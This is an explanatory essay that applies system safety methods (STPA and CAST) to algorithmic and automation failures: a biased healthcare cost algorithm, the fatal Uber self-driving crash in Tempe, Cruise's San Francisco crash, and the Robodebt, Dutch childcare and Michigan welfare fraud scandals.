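Analysts using STPA also look for reasons why a safeguard or a safe command might have no effect. Here the doctors were the safeguard, and they made little difference. Black patients made up 19.2% of the people in the programme, compared with 18.3% if patients had been picked at random from those with similar scores and 26.9% if those with the most predicted chronic illnesses had been picked. The control structure also suggests that patients with low enough costs might never come to the doctors' attention, because doctors received no prompt about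 anyone below the 55th percentile.

### Measuring need instead of cost

The obvious requirement is that the maker train and test the algorithm on a measure of health. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated its effect in two ways, and the results are easy to confuse.

The larger estimate comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the threshold for automatic places with sicker Black patients from below it, until the patients on either side were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of places from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which a real algorithm would have to predict.

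They also trained three new models that differed only in what they learned to predict. When the model predicted total costs, 14.1% of the patients in its highest-risk group were Black. The share rose to 21.0% for a model that predicted avoidable costs, such as those of emergency visits, and to 26.7% for one that predicted active chronic illnesses. This last figure is a better guide to what a hospital could achieve by measuring need directly, and it is still nearly double the share under the total-cost model.

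The maker confirmed the bias in its own data on almost 3.7 million patients. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients. The maker and the researchers then tried predicting a combination of health and cost, keeping the rest of the model the same. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

The change makes the model worse at identifying high-cost patients, which is a drawback if the hospital also wants to save money. The highest-risk group accounted for 16.5% of all costs when the model predicted costs, but only 12.1% when it predicted chronic illnesses. STPA cannot determine how much this matters, because that depends on which losses the stakeholders chose and how they rank them.

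This worked example also benefits from hindsight. An analyst using STPA before the algorithm's release could have asked whether costs reflect need equally well for every group, but answering would still have required linking the scores to health records, as Obermeyer and colleagues did.

### Extending the method to AI development

The most damaging decision in the healthcare case came before any hospital used the algorithm, so an analysis that covers only an AI system's operation can miss important causes. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA to development as well as use, and asked whether AI's distinctive features required major changes to the method.

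They analysed three systems:

- A linear regression model under development in the Netherlands, which would warn clinicians of sepsis in preterm babies before they suspected it.
- A Canadian system that would set insulin doses in an artificial pancreas, using reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards. No person would approve each dose.
- Text-to-image software that artists use to make storyboards for videos.

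For the medical systems, the researchers relied on published papers and conversations with developers. For the storyboards, they interviewed eight people and held a workshop with 15 participants.

Rismani and colleagues drew three control diagrams for each system. Depending on the case, these covered data collection, model building and testing, and model use. The controllers in a development diagram are mostly people, such as data scientists and product managers. They control datasets and models, among other things, and their commands include decisions about which data to collect and how strict to make a safety filter.

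To draw the diagrams, the analysts had to decide who controlled whom. If a hospital lets doctors ignore the sepsis alert, the alert is feedback to the doctor, but if the hospital requires them to act on it, the software constrains the doctor and belongs higher in the diagram. The healthcare algorithm had both roles because it put some patients forward automatically and only suggested others.

The hazards ranged from poor data processing and unsuitable tests of a model to misuse of the finished product. In the sepsis case, they included a model that clinicians could not interpret and a clinician misdiagnosing a patient. In the storyboard case, one hazard was that a video might spread false and harmful information.

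The unsafe control actions behind these hazards were often malfunctions, such as an insulin pump failing to release enough insulin. Others were bad design decisions. For example, the sepsis team might train its model on clinical measurements that already reflected a doctor's suspicion of infection. The model could then score well in tests by detecting that suspicion, but be of little use as an early warning. Others were communication failures, such as developers receiving the wrong safety requirements or having no time to meet the requirements before a launch.

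Rismani and colleagues often found missing feedback between teams when they traced the causes. Developers commonly train a model on data that another group collected earlier, with no way to report problems back to that group. In the storyboard case, an analyst responsible for social harms sent safety requirements to the data scientists through a product manager, but received no feedback from them about the dataset. Rismani and colleagues suggest that a company with this gap may need someone to approve the quality of its data.

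The researchers conclude that the four steps apply to AI with only a few adaptations. The largest is to include loss of privacy, autonomy, creativity and diversity alongside death and injury. They recommend looking for such losses in published lists of algorithmic harms and industry regulations, and by consulting the communities affected. They also wrote a guideline for people with no training in system safety, called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), which suggests where to draw boundaries and gives examples of hazards.

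Some of their hazards are looser than the handbook allows. They define a hazard as a potential source of harm, but Leveson and Thomas warn that a definition this broad covers almost everything. One hazard in the sepsis case is that the model does not meet its performance requirements. The handbook advises against such hazards because the requirements may be wrong. In the healthcare case, for example, a requirement to predict costs accurately would have been wrong.

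*RL-STPA* (2026) raises more doubt about whether the method transfers easily, finding that the steps fit ordinary engineered components but need reinterpreting when the controller is a trained neural network. The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because many of the controllers that Rismani and colleagues studied were people. Rismani and colleagues also acknowledge that developers may not understand what a model has learned, which makes it hard to draw a boundary around the model. This lack of understanding also makes the last step harder, because the analyst has to work out what the controller believes. An analyst can ask a doctor, but it is much harder to work this out from a neural network's internal numbers.

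The three case studies show that people can use STPA on AI systems, but they are weak evidence that it works better than other methods. Rismani and colleagues did the analyses and assessed the benefits themselves, although they checked their results with experts and against earlier research. Four graduate students tested a draft of the guideline. None of the cases involved an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision. *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), an earlier case study of text-to-image software, used both STPA and failure mode and effects analysis but completed neither.

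### What the analysis produces

The main product of STPA is a set of requirements, each assigned to a controller. For the care programme, they might include the following:

- The maker must train and test the algorithm on a measure of health.
- The managers must regularly compare the health of Black and White patients who have similar scores.
- Doctors must be able to nominate patients whom the algorithm did not refer.

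The second requirement gives the managers the feedback they lacked. Anyone who questions a requirement can trace it back to the unsafe command it prevents, and from there to a hazard and a loss. If the hospital replaces the algorithm, its staff can use the same links to see which parts of the analysis to repeat. Leveson and Thomas also use the results to plan tests and choose warning signs to watch for once the system is running.

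Rismani and colleagues value this traceability because it connects a harm to the people who can prevent it. They also note that a diagram of commands and feedback leaves out much of how people work together, such as decisions that colleagues make jointly. The analysis also takes time and expertise. Interviews with 30 practitioners for *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) suggested that it would be hard to fit into the industry's fast pace, and *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends that AI companies start with a small trial by one or two people.

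STPA does not produce a probability. Leveson and Thomas consider early estimates of likelihood unreliable, and report that engineers on real projects have dismissed hazards as extremely unlikely when there were reasonable ways for them to occur. They suggest ranking results by the losses they could lead to. This would not help the hospital much, because every row in the table of unsafe control actions could end in a patient's death. To decide which problem to fix first, the managers would need to know how many patients each one affects, which they would have to get from data like Obermeyer's.

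## What caused the fatal Uber crash in Tempe?

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 running Uber's experimental software. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency, but she was looking down while her phone streamed a television show.

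The times and speeds below come from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The board named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also found contributing causes at Uber and in Arizona's government, so the crash is a good test of what system safety adds when one person has plainly failed to do her job.

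### The last six seconds

The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The software then repeatedly changed its classification of her.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
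| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; a one-second delay begins |
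| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the delay ends and an alarm sounds |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | The operator takes the wheel |

The car slowed slightly during these seconds because it was approaching a planned right turn. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

To predict where an object would go, the software combined its past positions with a goal typical of its class. For example, it assumed that a bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions, so although Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, it treated her after each change as a new object with no history of movement. The software also had no goal for unknown objects, so it treated them as stationary.

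Uber's automated driving system never classified the victim as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it would not have predicted by default that she would cross, because she was outside a crosswalk. It could still have predicted this from her movement if its classification of her had stayed the same.

By 1.2 seconds before the impact, the car could no longer steer around the pedestrian. Stopping in time would have required braking harder than 0.71 g, the limit Uber had set for the software. The brakes could manage about 0.92 g on that road. In such an emergency, the software waited one second before responding, which Uber called "action suppression". Uber added the delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake or swerve violently. The delay also gave the operator time to take over, but the software did not alert her when it began.

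After the one-second delay, the software would brake as hard as its limit allowed only if that would prevent the collision altogether. Hard braking could no longer do that, so the software sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown. The driving system recorded no sensor or system failures on the trip, and both the delay and the braking rule worked as Uber had designed them.

The Volvo also had its own collision warning and automatic braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash with this system on and found that it would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. The simulated car missed Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of her walk and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and the pedestrian braking was designed for speeds up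 to 43 mph, about as fast as the car was going. But an independent track test at the same speed, using a motorised dummy with a bicycle, found that a standard XC90 either stopped in time or slowed significantly. The NTSB concluded that the factory system "might have prevented or at least mitigated" the crash.

The remaining safeguard was the operator, who spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react in time to prevent the crash.

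### From the driver's seat to the federal government

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road while the other logged unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made logging easier and gave both jobs to one person. Uber told the NTSB that this was an operational decision, which allowed it to run more cars. The change left nobody to spot what the driver missed or remind her of her duties, and she now had to look away from the road occasionally to use the tablet. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, used two operators.

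Each car had a camera pointing at the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the video, usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 these checks caught 18 operators breaking the company's phone policy. Uber retrained nine and fired nine. Uber therefore knew that some operators used their phones, and it could have used the video to find out how many.

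The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed video of this operator before the crash. She had no reprimands on her record, and Uber had given her an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. In STAMP's terms, her managers' process model was that she was a good employee, and they were not collecting the feedback that could have corrected it.

Uber's trainers also taught operators to look out for jaywalkers, but the software's designers had not allowed for jaywalking. The trainers used motorised dummies on a closed course, and operators routinely met real jaywalkers on the road. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. A safety manager would naturally have connected the trainers with the designers, but Uber's self-driving division had no dedicated safety manager, safety department or formal safety plan. The head of operations handled safety as an extra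 duty and had no experience in safety management.

The city's design of the median also had some influence. Signs there told pedestrians not to cross, but a decorative brick pattern looked like a path leading to the road. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet away. The NTSB listed Herzberg's crossing among the contributing factors, along with the methamphetamine in her blood, which may have impaired her judgment. After the crash, the city replaced the bricks with rocks.

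Arizona required almost nothing of companies that tested self-driving cars with a person inside. They did not have to apply for permission or explain how they would keep the operator attentive. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) invited developers to submit safety self-assessments but did not require or evaluate them. Sixteen developers had submitted one by late 2019, while 62 held permits to test in California alone.

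Software designers, managers and state officials all relied on the operator as a safeguard. The designers delayed braking partly so that she could act first, the managers removed the second operator and seldom checked on the one who remained, and the state required little more than her presence. Several protections therefore failed at once when she looked down.

### Why the decisions made sense

An investigator using Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory (CAST) tries to explain why each controller's decision seemed reasonable to them, even if it was wrong. The investigator asks what the controller was responsible for, what they knew and believed, and what pressures they faced. Kroll and colleagues also start from the premise that people running a system should generally be presumed to have acted in good faith on the information they had.

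The NTSB did not present its investigation as a CAST analysis, but its report contains much of what one would need.

| Decision | Why it seemed reasonable | What it overlooked |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's engineers delay emergency braking | False alarms could cause violent manoeuvres | The operator might not be looking, and got no warning |
| Uber and Volvo switch off the factory braking | The radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritise between two sets of commands | Uber's software did not replace everything the factory system could do |
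| Managers remove the second operator | The tablet made logging simple enough for one person, and Uber could run more cars | The second person also provided another pair of eyes |
| Arizona does not review tests with a person inside | Someone in the car could take control | Nobody checked how companies kept that person attentive |

The NTSB does not report the state's reasoning, so the reason given here is a guess based on the state's rules. The other reasons come from Uber or Volvo, and each is sensible on its own. Together they are an example of the drift Rasmussen described.

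After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on which system's braking commands should take priority. The technical obstacle was real but solvable, so an investigator would next ask why nobody had solved it before testing on public roads. The NTSB does not answer that question or explain why the designers left out jaywalkers.

CAST can also make the operator's behaviour easier to understand. Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, pointed out in a separate statement that she had made the same trip successfully 73 times. That experience gave her reason to believe that the car would drive safely, which helps explain why she felt able to look away. It does not excuse her doing so, and she knew that Uber banned phones at the wheel.

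### Where the published analyses disagree

The most detailed academic analysis is by Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*. He studied 48 documents, including the NTSB's files, Uber's safety reviews and investigative journalism, and sorted the causes into five domains of sociotechnical risk:

- Structural risks come from the way parts depend on one another. The failure to classify Herzberg prevented the software from predicting her path, which in turn prevented it from acting early.
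- Organisational risks come from weak management and supervision, such as the lack of a safety management system.
- Technological risks come from the limits of the machinery. With Volvo's simpler braking system off, the car depended entirely on experimental software to avoid a collision.
- Epistemic risks come from gaps in what people know about the system. Managers reportedly took days to review some near misses, including one in which a test car drove on the pavement.
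- Cultural risks come from shared values and beliefs. Uber reportedly put great weight on the number of miles its cars drove themselves, and staff had no authority to halt testing if they thought the cars were unsafe.

Macrae argues that these risks reinforced one another. For instance, the desire for more miles reportedly contributed to the decision to use one operator per car. The evidence is uneven, since the first three domains rest largely on the NTSB's documents, while much of the evidence for the last two comes from press interviews with current and former staff. Macrae calls the framework provisional because he built it from a single case and some of the reporting on it is contested.

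In *Models and methods for collision analysis*, Stanton, Salmon and colleagues (2019) compared eight methods by applying each to the crash. They recommended Rasmussen's AcciMap, along with an accompanying Actor Map. The Actor Map shows who could have helped create the conditions for a crash, and the AcciMap shows what they decided and did. Stanton and Salmon say in *Actor Map and AcciMap* that using the two together moves attention from the driver and pedestrian to wider influences. The comparison relied on expert judgment, according to the related report for the RAC Foundation, a British motoring research charity. It therefore indicates which method experts found most suitable for road crashes, but not which one would prevent the most crashes.

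The analyses agree on most of the facts but differ on how to rank the causes. The NTSB puts the operator's inattention first and treats Uber's failings as contributing factors. Macrae gives no cause priority, and Leveson would reject any ranking because she holds that accidents have no root cause. The ranking affects what readers remember, but not necessarily what gets fixed. The NTSB addressed its six recommendations to Uber, governments and an association of state officials, not to operators.

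Accounts also differ on how well the car was working. Landsberg wrote that it was performing as well as expected or better, and that this made Uber complacent. But according to press reports that Macrae cites, the car needed human intervention every one to three miles in the three weeks before the crash, and test cars were damaged almost every other day in the month before it.

The NTSB attributes the operator's distraction to automation complacency, which research links to systems that rarely fail. If the press reports are right, complacency is a weaker explanation for her behaviour, and Uber had less excuse for having her work alone. That night, the software handed control back to her once, about 19 minutes before the crash.

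Accounts of why Uber restricted braking also differ. Uber told the NTSB it was worried about false alarms, whereas press reports connect the restrictions to a target of no more than one "bad experience" per ride. Both could be true, since a false alarm that throws passengers forward is also a bad experience. The two explanations suggest different remedies, though. Better sensors would reduce false alarms, but if the target stayed in place, the pressure for smooth rides could weaken the next safeguard too.

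### Blame and the moral crumple zone

In March 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. The following year, a grand jury indicted the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Many critics saw a pattern in the case that the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that when an automated system fails, its human operator can similarly absorb the blame despite having had only limited control over what happened. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

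Tempe only partly fits this description. Several people made decisions that removed a safeguard, and the only one who faced criminal charges, the operator, was among the least powerful. But the operator had control at the crucial moment, because touching the brake or turning the wheel would have disengaged the software immediately. Tempe's police also concluded that the collision was avoidable, according to Visual Expert's *Death By Uber Part 2*, a critical commentary on their reconstruction.

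The usual reply to Elish is that system causes do not remove individual responsibility. A manager who leaves a safe unlocked has done something wrong, but so has the employee who takes the money. By the same reasoning, Uber's poor supervision does not excuse someone who knew the rule and broke it during most of the driving on a shift.

That reply is sound, but it concerns punishment, and CAST is meant to help prevent accidents. Convicting one operator would have done little for safety if Uber had put another one alone in the same seat with nobody checking the video. US law partly separates prevention from punishment. The NTSB does not assign blame, and lawyers cannot use its reports as evidence in civil suits for damages. Part of Elish's criticism still holds, because the criminal case dealt with only one of the people whose decisions mattered.

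### Cruise's crash in San Francisco

After the Tempe crash, Uber kept Volvo's automatic braking on, ended the one-second delay and let the software brake hard even when that would only make a collision less severe. The software also kept an object's past positions after reclassifying it, and accounted for the possibility of jaywalking. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided Herzberg. When testing resumed in December 2018, each car again had two operators, and a camera system sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds. Uber also set up an independent safety department.

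Pennsylvania used lessons from the crash in its guidance for testing automated vehicles, but Arizona had not changed its rules by the time of the NTSB's report. In 2021, NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. Investigators hired by Cruise found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. Pulling over is often safe after a minor collision, but here it was an unsafe control action based on a false process model. Uber's software also had a false process model: it tracked Herzberg until the impact but never classified her correctly or predicted her path.

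California had a permit system, which Arizona lacked, but its regulators still depended on Cruise for feedback. Cruise's staff played video of the crash in meetings with officials without explaining that the car had dragged the woman, and connection problems may have kept some officials from seeing the dragging. The investigators blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude towards regulators, among other failings. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

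There was no operator to blame, so responsibility fell on people higher in the control structure. Cruise's chief executive resigned and the company dismissed nine other executives. In November 2024, Cruise admitted filing a false report about the crash to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. The fine did not penalize the decisions that led to the crash.

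## Were the welfare algorithm scandals accidents of the same kind?

In the 2010s, governments in Australia, the Netherlands and the US state of Michigan used software to find people who had received benefits they were not entitled to. All three pursued tens of thousands of people who had done nothing wrong. Nobody involved in the Tempe crash wanted it, but officials in these cases did want to recover more money, so it is harder to say whether the false debts were accidents.

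### How Robodebt created false debts

Robodebt was a debt recovery scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services (DHS) ran from 2015 to 2019. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) investigated it, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the overview of the commission's findings. DHS compared the income that welfare recipients had declared each fortnight with the income their employers had reported to the tax office, often as one figure for the whole year. If the two records disagreed, DHS wrote to the recipient asking them to explain the difference online.

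Many people never replied. Others confirmed the employer's figure without knowing how DHS would use it. In both cases the software divided the figure evenly among the fortnights it covered and recalculated the benefit as if the person had earned that average each fortnight. DHS then demanded repayment of the difference and could add a 10% penalty.

Australian law bases these benefits on what someone earns each fortnight, so that people get help when they have little or no income. Deanna Amato, whose court case helped end the scheme, worked full time for the first half of a financial year and then claimed a student benefit. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* quotes her evidence that it was "really obvious" DHS had averaged her wages over the whole year.

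A made-up example with the same pattern shows where the debt came from. Suppose a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar a person earns above A$100 that fortnight. (The real rules were more complicated.) Someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year, or A$26,000 in total, then loses the job and claims the benefit for the remaining 13.

| While on the benefit | True figures | Figures after averaging |
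|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight | A$0 | A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 |
| Reduction in benefit per fortnight | A$0 | (A$1,000 − A$100) × 0.5 = A$450 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | A$500 | A$50 |
| Overpayment in 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$450 × 13 = A$5,850 |
| Debt with the 10% penalty | A$0 | A$6,435 |

This person declared everything correctly and owes nothing, but DHS demands back all but A$65 of the A$6,500 it paid.

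Averaging works only for people who earn about the same every fortnight, and few recipients did. According to The Conversation, government data showed that, among recipients with earnings, incomes were stable for less than 3% of those on youth benefits, about 5% of those on the main unemployment and adult student benefits, and 5–10% of those on parenting benefits.

Before Robodebt, DHS checked about 20,000 of the most suspicious mismatches a year, and its officers asked employers for details where necessary. Under Robodebt, it planned about 783,000 reviews for 2016–17, according to *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), a report by the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman. Recipients now had to prove earnings from up to five years earlier, although DHS's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. By late January 2017, DHS had used averaging to raise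 debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

### Why the warnings changed nothing

Uber's managers rarely looked at the video showing what their operators were doing. Australian officials, by contrast, received repeated and mostly correct warnings about Robodebt. DHS ran the scheme, and the Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for benefits policy.

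| Date | Feedback | Who received it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | In-house lawyers warn that averaging may conflict with the law | DSS | DSS tells DHS that the law must change, but the proposal that goes to Cabinet leaves out averaging and claims that no new law is necessary |
| 2015 | In pilots, only about 40% of people make contact | DHS | DHS launches the online system without properly evaluating the pilots |
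| December 2016 to January 2017 | Journalists and welfare groups describe false debts | Ministers | Ministers defend the scheme and attack its critics |
| From March 2017 | Tribunal members rule that averaging alone cannot prove a debt | DHS | DHS corrects the individual cases and carries on |
| August 2018 | Outside solicitors advise in a draft that the law does not allow averaging | DSS | DSS never has the advice finalised or acts on it |
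| March 2019 | Government lawyers advise that averaging cannot establish a debt in a case before the Federal Court | DHS | DHS recalculates that debt as zero, hoping to end the case, and seeks further advice |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advises that averaged income cannot support a debt without further evidence | The government | In November, the government stops raising debts on averaged income alone |

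Acting on the 2014 advice would have been awkward because the government would have had to ask Parliament to retrospectively change the rules under which people had received benefits years before. The Royal Commission had no doubt that Parliament and the public would have resisted. The government was also counting on the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

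The tribunal rulings show how an organisation can comply with feedback without learning from it. Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, decided in March 2017 that averaging was unlawful, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. If DHS disagreed with such rulings, it was supposed to refer them to DSS, which could appeal to a higher level of the tribunal. Instead, DHS carried out the tribunal's orders for the person who had complained and kept using averaging on everyone else. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other recipients and their lawyers could not easily find out that DHS was losing these cases.

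Legal advice also tended not to reach anyone senior. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, criticised the practice of leaving advice in draft and called the in-house lawyers' approach "remarkably passive", according to Lawyers Weekly's *Compromised in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report*.

The Ombudsman's investigation was the best chance for someone outside the two departments to intervene, and it ended up protecting the scheme. Glenn found many faults in the letters, the website and the help people got, but he was satisfied that the debts were "accurate, based on the information which is available to DHS at the time". He was right in the narrow sense that the software usually did the arithmetic correctly. However, his report did not address whether the law allowed DHS to demand money on so little information, and for the next two years ministers cited the report as proof that the law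 did.

DSS first gave the Ombudsman new in-house advice that supported averaging as a last resort, and left out the 2014 advice. When he pressed for the 2014 advice, officials supplied it with a false explanation of why it no longer applied. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Serena Wilson, a senior DSS official, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It also found that Mark Withnell, a DHS manager, had intentionally misled DSS officers while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal.

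These findings limit how far a false process model can explain Robodebt. The Therac-25's makers seem to have believed their own assurances that it was safe. At least two of the Australian officials knowingly gave false feedback, which gave people above or outside their departments a false process model. An investigator using Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory (CAST) can include deliberate deception among the causes, but has to drop the usual assumption that people acted in good faith.

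### Compensation and blame in Australia

In 2020 the government promised to refund debts that rested wholly or partly on averaging. It repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. The refunds did not compensate people for their distress or for the time they went without their money. In June 2021 the Federal Court approved a class action settlement (Murphy, 2021, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*). The settlement required the government to pay A$112 million in interest, including legal costs (Human Rights Law Centre, *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*). The judge called the scheme a "massive failure of public administration" (Jenkins, 2021, *Robodebt failures 'should have been obvious' to senior public servants, judge finds*).

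Services Australia's *Notice of proposed settlement* (2025) explains that the class action had alleged that the government was negligent or had unjustly enriched itself. Evidence from the Royal Commission then supported a more serious claim, misfeasance in public office, in which officials know they are acting unlawfully or are recklessly indifferent to whether they are. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. In June 2026 the Federal Court dealt with the new agreement and the setting aside of the old one in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026).

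Nobody has gone to prison. The anti-corruption commission found serious corrupt conduct by Withnell and Wilson but did not refer them to prosecutors, because their key admissions to the commission cannot be used in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was too weak. It cleared four others of corrupt conduct, including Scott Morrison, who had authorised the proposal's development when he was social services minister and later became prime minister.

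### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority paid childcare benefit in advance and checked afterwards whether parents qualified. From 2013 it used a risk model, which learned from past cases, to choose applications for its staff to review. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. In *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), Amnesty International reported that the staff who reviewed the applications did not know why the model had given an application a high risk score.

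A high score led to a check, and the law set the consequences of failing it. Parents had to pay part of the childcare costs themselves. If they could not prove that they had paid their full share, the authority reclaimed the entire year's benefit, which could be tens of thousands of euros. A parent who was a few hundred euros short could therefore owe as much as one who had claimed for a child who did not exist.

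Dobbe writes that more than 26,000 families were wrongly accused of fraud. Some had to sell their homes, and he also mentions forced divorces and suicides. He discusses the scandal together with SyRI, a separate Dutch fraud detection system that a court in The Hague ruled unlawful in 2020. In his view, the authorities lacked a process model that included what a false accusation would do to a family. With one, they could have written a safety constraint against unjustified accusations and given parents a proper way to contest them.

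The authority received conflicting feedback about its treatment of families. In March 2017 one of its own lawyers, Sandra Palmen, advised that it had wronged a group of parents who used the same childminding agency and should compensate them, but her superiors did not follow her advice. The National Ombudsman also called for compensation that August. But until October 2019 the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, held that the law required parents to repay in full. Australian officials had to ignore tribunal rulings to keep Robodebt going, whereas Dutch officials could cite the rulings of their country's highest administrative court.

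In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Unprecedented Injustice*, which criticised the government, Parliament and the judges as well as the tax authority. The cabinet resigned the next month. The state promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim, but the long process of assessing claims drew further complaints.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which could decide that a claimant had committed fraud without anyone reviewing the case. One of its methods, like Robodebt's, spread the earnings an employer reported for a quarter evenly over the weeks of that quarter. If the result did not match what a claimant had declared, the system sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the person had stopped using. Anyone who did not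 answer within ten days could receive a finding of fraud and a penalty of four times the disputed benefits.

Claimants had a right to appeal, but many first learned of the finding when the state seized their wages or tax refund, after the appeal deadline had passed. The agency therefore heard little from the people it had wrongly accused, and could take their silence as a sign that its decisions were sound. It stopped the fully automated findings in 2015, after claimants sued in federal court.

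A first review found no fraud in 93% of 22,427 automated cases, which is the error rate people usually quote. A fuller review in 2017 overturned 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings that the computer had made alone, and 44% of the 22,589 in which a person had played some part. Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that claimants could seek damages from the state for violating their right to due process. The state settled for $20 million that autumn.

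### How much was the software's fault?

Robodebt involved no artificial intelligence and hardly any technology. The false debts came from its averaging rule, whether staff or software applied it. From July 2015, while the online system was still being built, DHS staff applied the same approach by hand to 100,000 mismatches.

The software itself caused some of the harm. According to the Royal Commission, it sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, or counted the same job twice because an employer's name was written in two ways. But automation mattered more because it let DHS apply the rule to many more people. When an officer had to examine each file, DHS had the resources to review only the most suspicious cases, and the officer might notice that someone had worked for just half the year. DHS removed this check and sent 20,000 letters a week.

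In the Netherlands, the model and the law contributed different parts of the harm. The model made some parents more likely to be checked because of their nationality, and the repayment rule made those checks ruinous. Fixing the model would have spread the checks more fairly, but parents with a small gap in their paperwork would still have lost a year's benefit. A milder repayment rule would have protected parents from ruin, but some would still have been singled out for checks because of their nationality.

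Michigan's figures come closest to measuring what automation added. Findings were wrong about twice as often when no person took part. But the agency did not assign cases to people or computers at random, so the cases may have differed in other ways. Findings with some human involvement were still wrong 44% of the time, which suggests that the rules and questionnaires were bad enough to mislead people too.

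Testing only the software would have missed most of this. A bias test would have caught the Dutch model's use of nationality, but no one could have learned from the code about the repayment rule, or that Australian law required something other than averaging. The cases therefore support the claim that harm depends on the system around a program. They give weaker support for treating these systems as forerunners of advanced AI, because two of the three relied largely on simple rules.

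### Accident or policy?

Calling these events accidents could hide the fact that officials partly got what they wanted. Morrison said in January 2015 that he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". DHS staff left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would have to reply online, because the savings depended on not talking to them. Dutch politicians had demanded tougher action in 2013, after news reports that Bulgarian gangs were claiming Dutch benefits. Readers may take "accident" to mean that the system did something its makers didn't intend, and may forget to ask who chose the penalty or shifted the burden of proof.

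Robodebt was a failure even by its makers' standards. It saved far less than promised, and DHS had to bring in many temporary staff to handle enquiries. But this defence rests on the government's losses. If nobody had challenged the scheme in the Federal Court, the government might have kept the A$746 million it later refunded, and officials could have called the scheme a modest success.

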